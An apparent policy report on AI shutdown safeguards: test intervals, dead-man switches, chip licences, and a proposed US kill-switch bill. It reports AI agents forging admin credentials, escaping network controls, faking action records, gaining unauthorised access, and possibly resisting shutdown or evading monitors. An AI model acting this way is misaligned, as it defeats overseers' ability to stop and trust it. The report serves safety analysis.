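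Repairs can keep a safeguard out of service for longer than hidden faults do. In another of Lundteigen and Rausand's examples, a repair takes a month, and staff take both copies of the safeguard out of service whenever either needs repair. The time lost to repairs is then 57 times the time lost to hidden faults. Keeping the working copy on during the repair removes almost all of the time lost to repairs.

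### The switch at Buncefield

At 18:50 on 10 December 2005, petrol began flowing into Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England. A gauge measured the level and was supposed to set off three alarms as the tank filled. An independent high-level switch, set above the alarm levels as a standby, should have sounded a final alarm and closed the valves automatically.

The gauge stuck at 03:05. The alarms depended on its reading, so they stayed silent, and the control room staff, who relied on them, did not realise the tank was still filling. The switch did not respond either. Petrol began to spill from the roof at 05:37, and the vapour exploded shortly after 06:00. The explosion injured more than 40 people, and the fire lasted five days.

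The official investigation, COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield* (2011), traced the switch's failure to the way staff tested it. They raised a lever on the switch to simulate a full tank. Afterwards they had to return the lever to horizontal and padlock it there, because lowering it any further disabled the switch. The maintenance contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock only prevented tampering, so they left it off, and nobody working at the site knew that it mattered. Without the padlock, the lever could stay down after a test or fall down by itself.

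The formula assumes that every test leaves the safeguard in working order, which was not true at Buncefield. Suppose that 2 per cent of tests leave a safeguard disabled until the next one. With monthly tests, the chance of failure is then about 2.4 per cent instead of 0.4 per cent, and more frequent testing cannot bring it below 2 per cent. Having a second person check the lever after each test would have done more good than extra tests.

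The depot's control room screen showed a red emergency stop button that did nothing because nobody had ever connected it. Some supervisors did not know this, and the contractor had never tested the button. Auditors who examined the depot's safety arrangements concentrated on whether a system was in place and did not check that it worked.

The gauge, by contrast, was in constant use, and its faults were obvious. It had stuck 14 times in just over three months. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and sometimes called the contractor, but nobody found the cause. Constant use therefore reveals faults, but the safeguard improves only if someone repairs them.

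### A filter that was missing for eleven months

Anthropic's filters against biological weapons are an AI example of a hidden failure, although the company meant them to run all the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025, when Anthropic activated them with other protections, until April 2026. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog, Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier.

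An always-on safeguard can stop working without anyone noticing. Users complain when a filter blocks harmless requests, but few people would report one that blocks nothing. Sending a harmless test request that the filter should block from each type of account every day would probably have exposed the gap within a day. But the people who wrote the test would have had to remember the contractors, whom the people who set up the filters had apparently missed.

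OpenAI's automatic stop, which failed to trigger in September, is a closer parallel to the Buncefield switch, because a real incident revealed the failure. If a switch stopped the system unless someone renewed its permission to run, many such faults would instead cause unnecessary stops, which people notice.

Monitors can also fail while they are running. In its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said its monitoring caught 50 per cent of simulated misbehaviour, according to Axios. A monitor that misses half of all attacks while running and is broken 5 per cent of the time would fail against 52.5 per cent of attacks. Monthly tests would reduce this only to about 50.2 per cent, so better detection would help far more than better maintenance.

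### Threats that can affect the safeguard

Unlike rising petrol, which does not tamper with the switch above it, an AI system might disable the tool for shutting it down. The chance of failure would then no longer depend mainly on ordinary faults, so more frequent testing would help less. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the system disables the tool before anyone uses it, the tool fails 33.5 per cent of the time with annual tests and 30.3 per cent with monthly ones.

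A system that could not interfere with the tool might still be able to tell when it was broken, and wait until then to act. What would matter then is the chance that the tool breaks at least once, which at 0.1 faults a year is 39 per cent over five years, however often staff test it. Monthly tests would shorten the average fault from six months to two weeks, but a system that needed only a few hours could still have plenty of time.

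A system can also damage a safeguard by accident. If a shutdown tool had depended on the package server that OpenAI's agents overloaded in July, the tool might have stopped working too.

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer uses an example from his fellow computer scientist Stuart Russell to explain why a capable system might interfere with a safeguard on purpose. A machine whose goal is to fetch coffee will fail if someone switches it off on the way. If it is intelligent enough to understand this, it has a reason to disable its off switch, even though nobody gave it a desire to survive. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal, including curing cancer or calculating the digits of pi.

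Any plan to wait until an AI system is dangerous and then switch it off has a serious problem, because the system may already be able to prevent its own shutdown by the time people recognise the danger. Conitzer notes that some experiments already support the idea that advanced AI systems may resist shutdown.

Whether a shutdown switch works depends largely on how far a system can progress between becoming dangerous and becoming able to block its shutdown. In the mathematical model by Bova and colleagues, the weaker tests have a 39 per cent chance of detecting a dangerous system by the time it is one unit past the threshold. Tests four times as sensitive raise this to 86 per cent. If systems became able to resist shutdown at that point, a switch used only after the weaker tests had detected danger would usually be used too late.

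The argument shows that a system would have a reason to resist, but the reason may be weak. A system that will finish its task in a few minutes gains little by disabling a switch that nobody is likely to use before then. If it expects people to catch the attempt and shut the system down sooner, it may do better by leaving the switch alone. Existing models also do not pursue a single goal as neatly as Russell's machine, and Conitzer acknowledges that a prompt is only one influence on a language model's output.

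In the July intrusion, the agents showed little sign of trying to protect themselves, but they gained the kind of access that a system would need to resist shutdown. They gained it while trying to get ordinary test results, so developers cannot assume that a system with no motive to resist shutdown also lacks the means.

### Replies to the argument

One option is to limit a system's permissions so that it cannot reach the switch. An agent that completes spreadsheets doesn't need to create accounts or manage servers. Such limits are useful whatever the system's goals, and they also prevent accidents. They fail if the software that enforces them has a flaw. In June, OpenAI's agents sent the package server a forged request for administrator rights, and OpenAI found that the server wrongly returned valid credentials. Strict limits also make agents less useful, so companies will be under pressure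 to relax them.

The switch can also use a separate route, so that operators might still cut the network connection or the power if the agents have compromised the software that carries the ordinary stop command. OpenAI concludes from the intrusion that controls for prevention, detection and mitigation must be independent of one another. On 9 July its network controls blocked an agent from connecting to the internet, but the agent got out through the package server. Separate routes help only if they do not share a weakness, such as an administrator account that controls both.

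A large system runs on many machines, so it has "no single plug to pull", as Axios puts it. Turning off one server might leave other copies running. MuleSoft's tool also blocks the credentials an agent needs for its work. The company says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, a strong claim from a vendor about its own product. Blocking credentials would not stop an agent from using stolen ones that the operator did not know about.

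Another approach addresses the motive directly by designing systems that accept shutdown when people want it. Conitzer points out that this works well only if people can judge when to shut a system down and then do so despite any temptation to keep enjoying its benefits. Training may also produce a system that appears to accept shutdown during evaluations but behaves differently elsewhere. Developers would therefore still need the other protections.

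Conitzer explores a more unusual design, in which the system's main goal is to be shut down. Its developers put it inside two nested barriers. The outer one is as strong as they can make it. The inner one is weak enough that any worrying ability would let the system through to a button that shuts it down. For example, the developers could set up a web page that shuts the system down as soon as it visits, so that it would switch itself off if it gained free access to the internet. A system too weak to reach the button would pursue its second goal, helping its users.

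If this design worked, the safeguard would activate at the right time even if no one had noticed the threat, and the system would have no reason to disable it. But a careless version could be dangerous, because the system might create other AI systems to make sure it stayed off, or spend time changing the world to suit its plan before pressing the button.

Conitzer gives an informal proof that nobody would create a dangerous system under this scheme, but the proof requires four strong assumptions. A system must be able to get through the inner barrier before any of its abilities becomes dangerous. Developers must test a system that can get through the barrier but is not yet dangerous, so abilities cannot jump too far at once. That system must press the button immediately, and people must then stop building stronger systems.

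The last assumption looks especially doubtful. A developer whose system keeps shutting itself down could strengthen the inner barrier and continue. Conitzer raises the same worry about other methods that rely on shutdown. OpenAI resumed its evaluations two days after it took the compromised server offline in July. Conitzer offers the design as one tool among others and warns against letting it create false confidence.

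### Constant operation and reserve

A safeguard that runs all the time gives its owners many more chances to find faults. Staff learn how it behaves and which parts depend on other systems. If an update breaks it, they may find out the same day, provided the failure is visible.

But an AI system also gets more chances to learn how a constantly running safeguard works. If training penalises a model whenever a monitor catches it misbehaving, the model may learn to behave well or just to avoid what the monitor detects. OpenAI's agents had begun to fake records of their own actions by July, and a monitor they had never encountered would have been harder for them to anticipate.

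Whether to keep a safeguard hidden depends on which is the greater danger, that the safeguard is broken or that the system evades it. Suppose a hidden safeguard has a 5 per cent chance of being broken and, if it works, a 10 per cent chance of being evaded, so it fails 14.5 per cent of the time. A safeguard in constant use might have only a 0.4 per cent chance of being broken but a 30 per cent chance of being evaded if it works, so it fails about 30 per cent of the time. If systems have not learned to evade safeguards at all, the one in constant use is clearly better.

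Secrecy also makes staff mistakes more likely. At Buncefield, the manufacturer did not explain the padlock to the people who installed and used the switch. A developer that tells only a few employees about a hidden monitor may create the same problem, since fewer people can maintain it or notice that it has stopped working. And if other agents can read about the monitor's first use, later uses will not surprise them.

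A developer can run one monitor continuously and keep a different one in reserve. Staff could test the reserve monitor on recordings of past incidents without exposing it to any running agent. These tests would not show whether the monitor was connected to current jobs or whether its alarm could still stop one. To check that, staff would need to run it on live jobs occasionally, ideally with models they do not intend to train further.

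### What a shutdown drill would have to test

A realistic drill would begin with the sort of ambiguous evidence a monitor produces, and responders would have to decide whether to stop anything. Timing would run from that evidence until the last copy had stopped. A drill that started with a shutdown order would leave out the time needed to decide, which OpenAI's 35-second figure also excludes.

The drill would also have to test whether responders can find everything they need to stop. Organisers could start several harmless jobs in unusual parts of the company's systems and count how many were still running afterwards. Missing something is a realistic risk, since OpenAI found another copy from its research model's family ten days after the July alert.

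A drill that stops a cooperative model does not show that the switch would work on one that resists. A model might also recognise the drill and behave better than it would in an emergency. Security specialists could play a resisting system, with administrator rights and permission to start new copies or lock responders out of their accounts. METR did something similar when it spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and, according to Axios, found several previously unknown weaknesses. Responders should confirm that a job has stopped by using evidence that the specialists cannot alter, such as network traffic measured by separate equipment.

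A full shutdown would interrupt research and perhaps services that customers rely on, so a company can begin with one research cluster and then halt small parts of its public service in turn. It would still need to test any system these parts share, such as the one that issues their credentials, because a fault there could make the whole shutdown fail. When the drill ends, someone who did not run it should check that every monitor and switch is working again.

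Even frequent drills provide limited evidence about rare failures. If a company runs one drill a year for five years and all five succeed, the chance of failure could still be as high as 45 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that the chance is below 5 per cent would take 59 successes in a row, and the drills would have to resemble the emergency and the safeguard stay much the same throughout.

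## Safeguards that stop a system unless permission is renewed

Drills can find faults in a shutdown tool, but a company can also design the tool so that a fault stops the system. An ordinary off switch works only if somebody notices a threat and sends a command that gets through. A dead man's switch, by contrast, stops a machine when a regular signal fails to arrive.

Many lawnmowers run only while the user holds a bar against the handle, so the engine stops if the user lets go, whether deliberately or because of a heart attack. Trains often have a stricter safeguard, because a driver who collapses may keep pressing a pedal. A warning sounds at intervals, and the train brakes unless the driver responds each time.

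A forum post, *Dead-switches as AI safety tools*, describes a simple version for AI in which a mechanical timer cuts power to a group of chips unless a person resets the timer, for instance once a week. A tripwire, by contrast, acts only when it detects a particular warning sign, so it can miss a threat its designers did not foresee.

With this reversed default, a hostile system that cut off the people who reset the timer would guarantee its own shutdown. To keep running, it would have to forge the permission or mislead whoever gives it. Accidents could also cause a shutdown. If a permission server had depended on the package server that OpenAI's agents overloaded in July, the outage would eventually have stopped the agents.

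### A licence inside the chip

The best-known AI version is *Secure, Governable Chips*, published in January 2024 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. The proposal would put a security module in every high-performance AI chip for data centres. The module would block the chip unless it had up-to-date software and, where the rules required one, a current operating licence, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. CNAS mainly wanted to make smuggled chips useless, but it added that the mechanism could be installed and left unused until a new threat arose.

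Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, worked out a minimal version. The licence is a small file containing the chip's identity, a serial number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that time a chip's operations. The regulator signs the file with a secret key. The chip holds a matching public key, which can confirm a signature but cannot create one. The chip then does the following:

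1. When it starts up, it looks in its memory for a licence.
2. It checks the signature, the identity and whether the serial number is higher than that of any licence it has already used.
3. It records the serial number, so that nobody can use the licence twice, and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. It runs normally while the meter counts down.
5. At zero, it stops and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it refuses to compute.

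In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) gives an example licence that allows 10^15 cycles, which would last about a week on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second. The regulator stops the chip by issuing no more licences. Petrie explains that this is an advantage because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place that is shielded and disconnected from the internet.

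The 2025 design is harder to defeat. It spreads thousands of small circuits across the chip. Each one controls an essential operation and checks for permission independently. Each circuit generates a random number and accepts only a licence signed for that number, so old licences don't work. An attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the chip. Petrie estimates that 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5 per cent of the area of an H100, a widely used AI chip made by NVIDIA.

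### How long the chip keeps running

If a regulator decides not to renew a chip's licence, the chip keeps running until its current licence expires. If the licence lasts for a period L and the decision comes at a random point within it, the chip runs for another L / 2 on average and L at most.

| Licence period | Average time left | Longest time left | Renewals a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 8,760 |
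| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | 365 |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | 52 |
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 12 |

The relevant column depends on how many chips the threat needs. If 10,000 chips have daily licences that expire at times spread evenly over the day, about 417 chips stop every hour once renewal is refused. A system that needs most of the chips is crippled early, but one that needs only a few can keep running for almost a full day.

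OpenAI's agents took about 13 hours to get from their first command at Hugging Face to administrator-level access, so even a licence that lasts one day could expire too late. Licences are therefore better as a backstop for a faster switch. OpenAI's Control Room is much faster, but it can halt only the jobs that the company knows about. In July, OpenAI took ten days to find a copy from the research model's family. With daily licences, that copy would have stopped within a day of a refusal. But OpenAI would have had to refuse licences to every chip that might be running it, which would have halted a great deal of other work. Petrie suggests that later designs could license particular models or jobs.

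The figures in the table also assume that nobody has saved any licences. An owner with three spare 30-day licences could keep a chip running for 105 days on average instead of 15. Petrie proposes that the regulator demand proof that a chip has used its earlier licences before issuing more. A chip could also run for longer if its meter counts work instead of time, because a chip that is busy for a quarter of each day could make a one-day allowance last four days.

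### Somebody still has to refuse

A dead man's switch protects against absent or disabled operators only if a person has to act at each renewal, but owners and regulators would want to automate renewal. Petrie (2024) expects most of the paperwork to be automated, and in one variant the regulator's key immediately signs requests from approved chips. A server that signs every request would keep a dangerous system running while everybody responsible was asleep. Somebody would have to notice the threat and stop the server, just as with an ordinary off switch. Automatic renewal would still solve the problem of slow execution, because one refusal eventually stops every licensed chip without anyone having to find them all.

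Even if a person must renew a system's permission, the system may keep running when it should stop. The OpenAI staff who let the run continue on 27 June would presumably have renewed its permission as well. Someone who approves the same request every morning will also probably stop examining it.

OpenAI's thirty-minute rule avoids some of this by reversing the default only after an alarm, when staff have a specific reason to look closely. But the rule works only if the monitor raises an alarm, whereas a licence expires even if no monitor has detected anything. A company could use both and give the licence a longer term, so that people review it less often and more carefully.

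### Older chips and stolen keys

Chips already in use would not contain the new circuits. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to make the hardware secure enough. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that the chips would then take four more years to become sufficiently widespread. A programme that began in January 2027 would therefore finish between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Ansari also warns that the opportunity may not last, because the plan relies on a few countries controlling the manufacture of advanced chips.

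A firmware update, which changes the software built into a chip, would be faster than adding purpose-built circuits but more vulnerable to physical tampering. Petrie thought in 2024 that an update could be ready within a year for chips already sold, if they had certain common security features, as the H100 appeared to. Owners would still have to install it.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that a significant fraction of the world's computing capacity will remain outside any such scheme during the transition. That fraction could fall quickly. If capacity doubled every year and every new chip needed a licence, unlicensed chips would provide only an eighth of total capacity after three years. But the number of unlicensed chips would fall only as owners retired them, so a system that needed a few thousand could still find enough.

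One commenter on the forum post objects that a dead man's switch works only if a model cannot copy itself to machines without one, and that anyone who could guarantee this would probably no longer need the switch. The post's author replies that a model would immediately become less capable if it lost a large share of its chips, but accepts that a superintelligent system could bypass any switch people made. The reply is stronger for a system that needs a whole data centre than for a small one.

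An attacker could also target the licensing system. Petrie points out that a thief with the signing key could issue unlimited licences, and that a saboteur who destroyed every copy of the key would permanently disable the chips. He recommends keeping backups in several places and using different keys for different batches of chips. These measures would not help if the licence server granted requests it should refuse. If it accepted forged requests, as OpenAI's package server did in June, a hostile system could renew its permission indefinitely.

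### Accidental stops

Stopping by default makes some failures worse. An attacker only has to block the renewals to disable licensed chips, whereas disabling chips with an ordinary off switch requires forging a stop command. A long network failure would also disable licensed chips by accident.

Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that operators have time to restore communications, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as emergency routes. Chips can also renew early, but each hour of protection against outages adds an hour of exposure to a real threat. A chip that renews its daily licence 12 hours before the old one expires can keep running through a 12-hour outage, but it also runs for an average of 24 hours, instead of 12, after a decision to refuse renewal.

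The circuits can fail as well. Suppose a chip has 10,000 circuits, each with a one-in-a-million chance per year of failing to work when it should, and one such failure is enough to spoil the chip's calculations. About 1 per cent of chips would then fail each year. Petrie acknowledges this risk, but says chip designers already manage it successfully for many other components.

### Who issues the licences

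*Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, treats whoever holds the signing key as the governing authority, regardless of the formal arrangements. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would let a national regulator or treaty body approve or refuse renewals according to the current risk. The holder could misuse this power, like any other held in reserve, and could do so by doing nothing. For example, a government in a trade dispute could shut down another country's data centres by letting their licences lapse.

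One response is to require several parties to approve each licence. Petrie mentions a rule under which two-thirds of the approved regulators must sign. Under the three-of-five rule from the earlier example of surveillance keyholders, with the same 90 per cent chance that each party signs in time, just under 1 per cent of renewals would fail. This would cause about three accidental stops a year with daily licences and one every ten years with 30-day licences. No single party could stop the chips or keep them running. But three parties would have to recognise a real threat before the chips stopped, so the rule is better suited to widely understood dangers than to sudden ones.

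### NVIDIA's objections

NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, rejects built-in switches altogether. It made its case in August 2025, after Chinese regulators had summoned its executives over suspected tracking features in its H20 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls such controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and a permanent flaw that users cannot remove. The company notes that hospital scanners and air-traffic systems use its chips. It compares building in a switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

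The company also cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The government kept a way to read the encrypted messages. Researchers found fundamental flaws, and the back door undermined users' trust. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* adds that American and allied users would have the same chips, so an enemy who found a flaw in the mechanism could use it against them.

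Some of this criticism applies less to an operating licence than to a hidden remote control. In its post, NVIDIA attacks switches that work without the user's knowledge or consent, whereas an owner would know about the licence and request each renewal. CNAS argued that its scheme required neither secret monitoring nor insecure back doors, and proposed it mainly for data-centre chips, not for those in scanners or cars. In a later piece, CNAS (2024) argued that some built-in controls are desirable and others are not, and gave Apple's Secure Enclave as an example of a desirable one. This module allows only legitimate system software to run on iPhones and MacBooks, which also helps to deter theft.

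The parking-brake comparison is harder to answer because it is fairly accurate. Under an operating licence, someone other than the owner would decide whether the chip could keep working. If one organisation held all the keys, there would still be a single point of failure, even with thousands of circuits on each chip. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the question, since foreign customers may avoid chips that the US government can disable, but those customers' distrust would be a real drawback regardless of who pointed it out.

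### Slowing instead of stopping

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a scheme in which a chip with a lapsed licence could run at reduced capacity, rather than shut down, until its operator obtained a new licence. A mistake would then do less damage, so the authority could justify refusing a licence on weaker evidence.

In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, the Princeton engineers Ma and Forzani (2026) studied how a chip might do this. They simulated an NVIDIA A100 chip and restricted its access to memory while it ran language-model calculations. Cutting a resource to an eighth of its normal level reduced performance by up to 80 per cent, and the chip settled at the new speed in less than a thousandth of a second. No single restriction worked for every stage. Shrinking the cache, the fast memory near the processor,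 greatly slowed the stage in which a model reads a prompt but had a negligible effect on the stage in which it writes an answer. Adding a delay to the cache mainly slowed the writing stage.

Cutting a chip's speed by 80 per cent makes a calculation take five times as long. If the agents' 13-hour advance through Hugging Face had depended entirely on their own computing speed, this cut would have stretched it to 65 hours. The actual delay would have been shorter, because agents also spend time waiting for other computers to respond. Slowing gives responders time but does not contain a threat, and a service that must answer immediately may be useless at a fifth of its normal speed. An authority could slow a chip when its licence lapses, then stop it a day later if nobody has renewed the licence.

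### What existed by December 2026

Nearly three years after the CNAS proposal, companies had developed ways to locate AI chips but had made much less progress on ways to stop them. CNAS noted in 2024 that some commercial hardware already used operating licences, though not ones built to resist a determined attacker. In April 2026, Ansari still classed the metering that AI chips would need for such licences as a plausible idea without a working prototype. Petrie and Peter Drotos have since published a security-block architecture in a public code repository. Ma and Forzani cite it, but their own slowing mechanisms exist only in simulation.

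Location checks are further along. In one method, a server at a known place sends a signal to a chip, which replies with proof of its identity, and the response time shows the farthest away the chip could be. Developers have demonstrated this on H100 chips, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. NVIDIA's monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, also reports where chips are. Its use was voluntary until NVIDIA began requiring it of cloud providers in Southeast Asia that wanted official partner status, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported in November 2026. In December, NVIDIA extended the requirement to all non-American "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict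 guidelines attached*.

American legislation has taken the same direction. The Chip Security Act, a bill against smuggling, would require companies to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, quotes a clause saying that the bill must not be read as requiring a "kill switch". A House committee approved a version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, and ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* reports that this version did not require chipmakers to add remote disabling. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that also backs the bill, lists a provision that the required mechanisms must not affect how the chips function.

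By November, the Senate had put the bill into its version of the annual defence act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Congressional leaders cleared it for the final text in early December, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but Congress had not yet passed the act. An earlier Senate text would also have had two departments study ways to modify the functions of illegally acquired chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy saw this as a route to a kill switch.

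NVIDIA cannot use its monitoring software to disable a chip, as Jacobs notes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. If the company finds one of its chips in a country where the law forbids it, the chip will keep working until someone with physical access or legal authority intervenes.

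## Government shutdown powers and emergency plans held in reserve

A government with authority over a data centre can order its owner to turn off chips that have no built-in switch. Governments can write such powers into law and plan how to use them years before an emergency, so that they don't have to spend time passing a law or negotiating a treaty during one. Officials would still have to recognise the emergency and give the order, and somebody would have to carry it out.

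### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House on 23 July. Within 90 days of enactment, the Department of Homeland Security would have to write rules requiring developers to keep the technical ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the services that depend on it to an earlier version.

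The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, that the company offers to others, and that earned the company at least $500 million in the previous calendar year. If regulators counted each model separately, a new one would be exempt for months. For example, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, earned nothing in 2025, so the rules could not have covered it before January 2027. The department could close this gap when it updates the definitions, which the bill requires every year.

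Only the secretary of homeland security could order a shutdown, after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. The secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a system down
- unintended conduct by a system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of damage
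- a system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitor or shutdown mechanism
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Three of these do not require harm to have occurred, so the government could in principle act early. But the last is broad enough to cover many ordinary malfunctions, a fault it shares with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025.

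A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, and the secretary would have five days to answer. If no answer came, the request would count as refused. The order would stay in force in the meantime. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court.

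A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. If it earned $500 million a year from the system, the maximum fine for each day of defiance would equal about two weeks' revenue. If it earned $20 billion, the fine would equal about nine hours' revenue, and the company might be willing to pay it.

The bill does not explicitly require regular tests of the shutdown tools, though the department's rules could. Under the bill, a technical defect is also not a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. If a switch failed once every ten years on average and each repair took a month, it would be out of service only about 0.8 per cent of the time. The lack of required tests is more serious, because a company that never looked for faults might not discover them until an emergency.

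### Why the July intrusion might not count

The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The exclusion has a sensible purpose, because testers try to provoke models into hiding their abilities or resisting shutdown, and a developer that had to report every time they succeeded might test less.

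However, the Hugging Face intrusion began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the bill's exclusion for testing applies. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which Hugging Face's production servers were not. But it doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could say that the agents were still working on their test tasks. The unreleased model also had no outside users or revenue, so an order might have applied to GPT-5.6 Sol but not to the unreleased model, which did most of the damage.

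The alert on 27 June gave about two weeks' warning, but the bill would probably have been even less useful then. The agents were still inside OpenAI's network and in the middle of an evaluation, so the exclusion would almost certainly have applied.

The same problem affects another case that supporters cite. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes three incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside companies. All three happened during cybersecurity evaluations. Congress could fix much of this problem by excluding only conduct that stays inside the test environment.

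The published draft of the AI Kill Switch Act is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so its drafters probably did not have a runaway test in mind. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) nevertheless reports concerns that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident.

The reporting deadline would not have helped either. A company would have 15 days after learning of a covered incident to report it, so OpenAI, which received its decisive alert on 19 July, could have waited until 3 August, by which time the attack was public. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares several of the shorter deadlines set by other rules and proposals.

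| Rule | Deadline for a report | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | 15 days | Proposed |
| AI Incident Reporting Act, also from Moran | 7 days | Proposed |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches | Voluntary code |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |

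The agents gained administrator-level access at Hugging Face in about 13 hours, so even a 24-hour report would have come too late to help the company. It could still have warned the next target.

### Arguments about the bill

Lieu argues that the government needs clear authority and a clear process for shutting down rogue models. One reason to agree is that, under the cost-loss rule, an official who counted all the harm would act sooner than a company that bears only part of it.

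David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, thinks companies can slow down by themselves. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) quotes him telling technology leaders to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He adds that they face massive liability if their products enable a truly damaging cyberattack. Liability gives a company more reason to consider other people's losses, but no company could pay for the damage from a large enough catastrophe.

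Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, tells Reason that the government is "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. He is probably right about speed. In September, OpenAI's staff took two and a half hours after an alert to stop one training run, and a cabinet secretary who first had to consult two other officials would presumably be slower. The bill would also require companies to have their own shutdown ability, which is more useful because their staff could use it without waiting for an order.

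Thierer also worries that companies would treat the legal requirement as a "false baseline of safety" and stop there instead of competing to be safer. OpenAI built its Control Room without a law requiring it, but only after its agents had broken into another company. A legal minimum matters most for developers that haven't yet had such an incident.

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates prefers mandatory monitoring. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, quotes his view that there are not yet AI systems that "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down". In the July intrusion, OpenAI's agents did take over other people's computers, but people could still stop them once they knew what was happening. The incident therefore mostly supports his preference for monitoring. It does not show that shutdown tools can wait, because monitoring is of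 little use if nobody can act on what it detects.

A secretary could also misuse the power. Under the bill, the secretary would both decide whether an incident had occurred and hear the first appeal. The requirement to report each order to Congress would expose an abusive one, but the company might remain shut down until a court intervened.

### Prospects in Congress

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January. Otherwise, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post that month, which should give him more influence over the next session's agenda.

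A separate Senate bill, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, would require a kill switch but let companies decide when to use it. *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Kennedy asked for unanimous consent to speed up the bill, and Rand Paul objected. Paul feared that the mandate would reach search engines and software for prescribing drugs, and proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy replied that another study could cause more delay. One objection was enough to block the request, so the episode is weak evidence of how many senators support the idea.

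Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). President Trump has said the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. If he vetoed the bill, overriding him would take every Democrat plus about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes bipartisan interest in several AI measures but describes the scope and timing of any laws as uncertain. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (4 December 2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas could become law.

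### Readiness for loss of control

Axios quotes Trump as saying of AI systems that we "always have something to stop them". *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND paper by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), is less reassuring. It examines how well governments and developers could detect a loss of control, decide that it was an emergency, and contain it.

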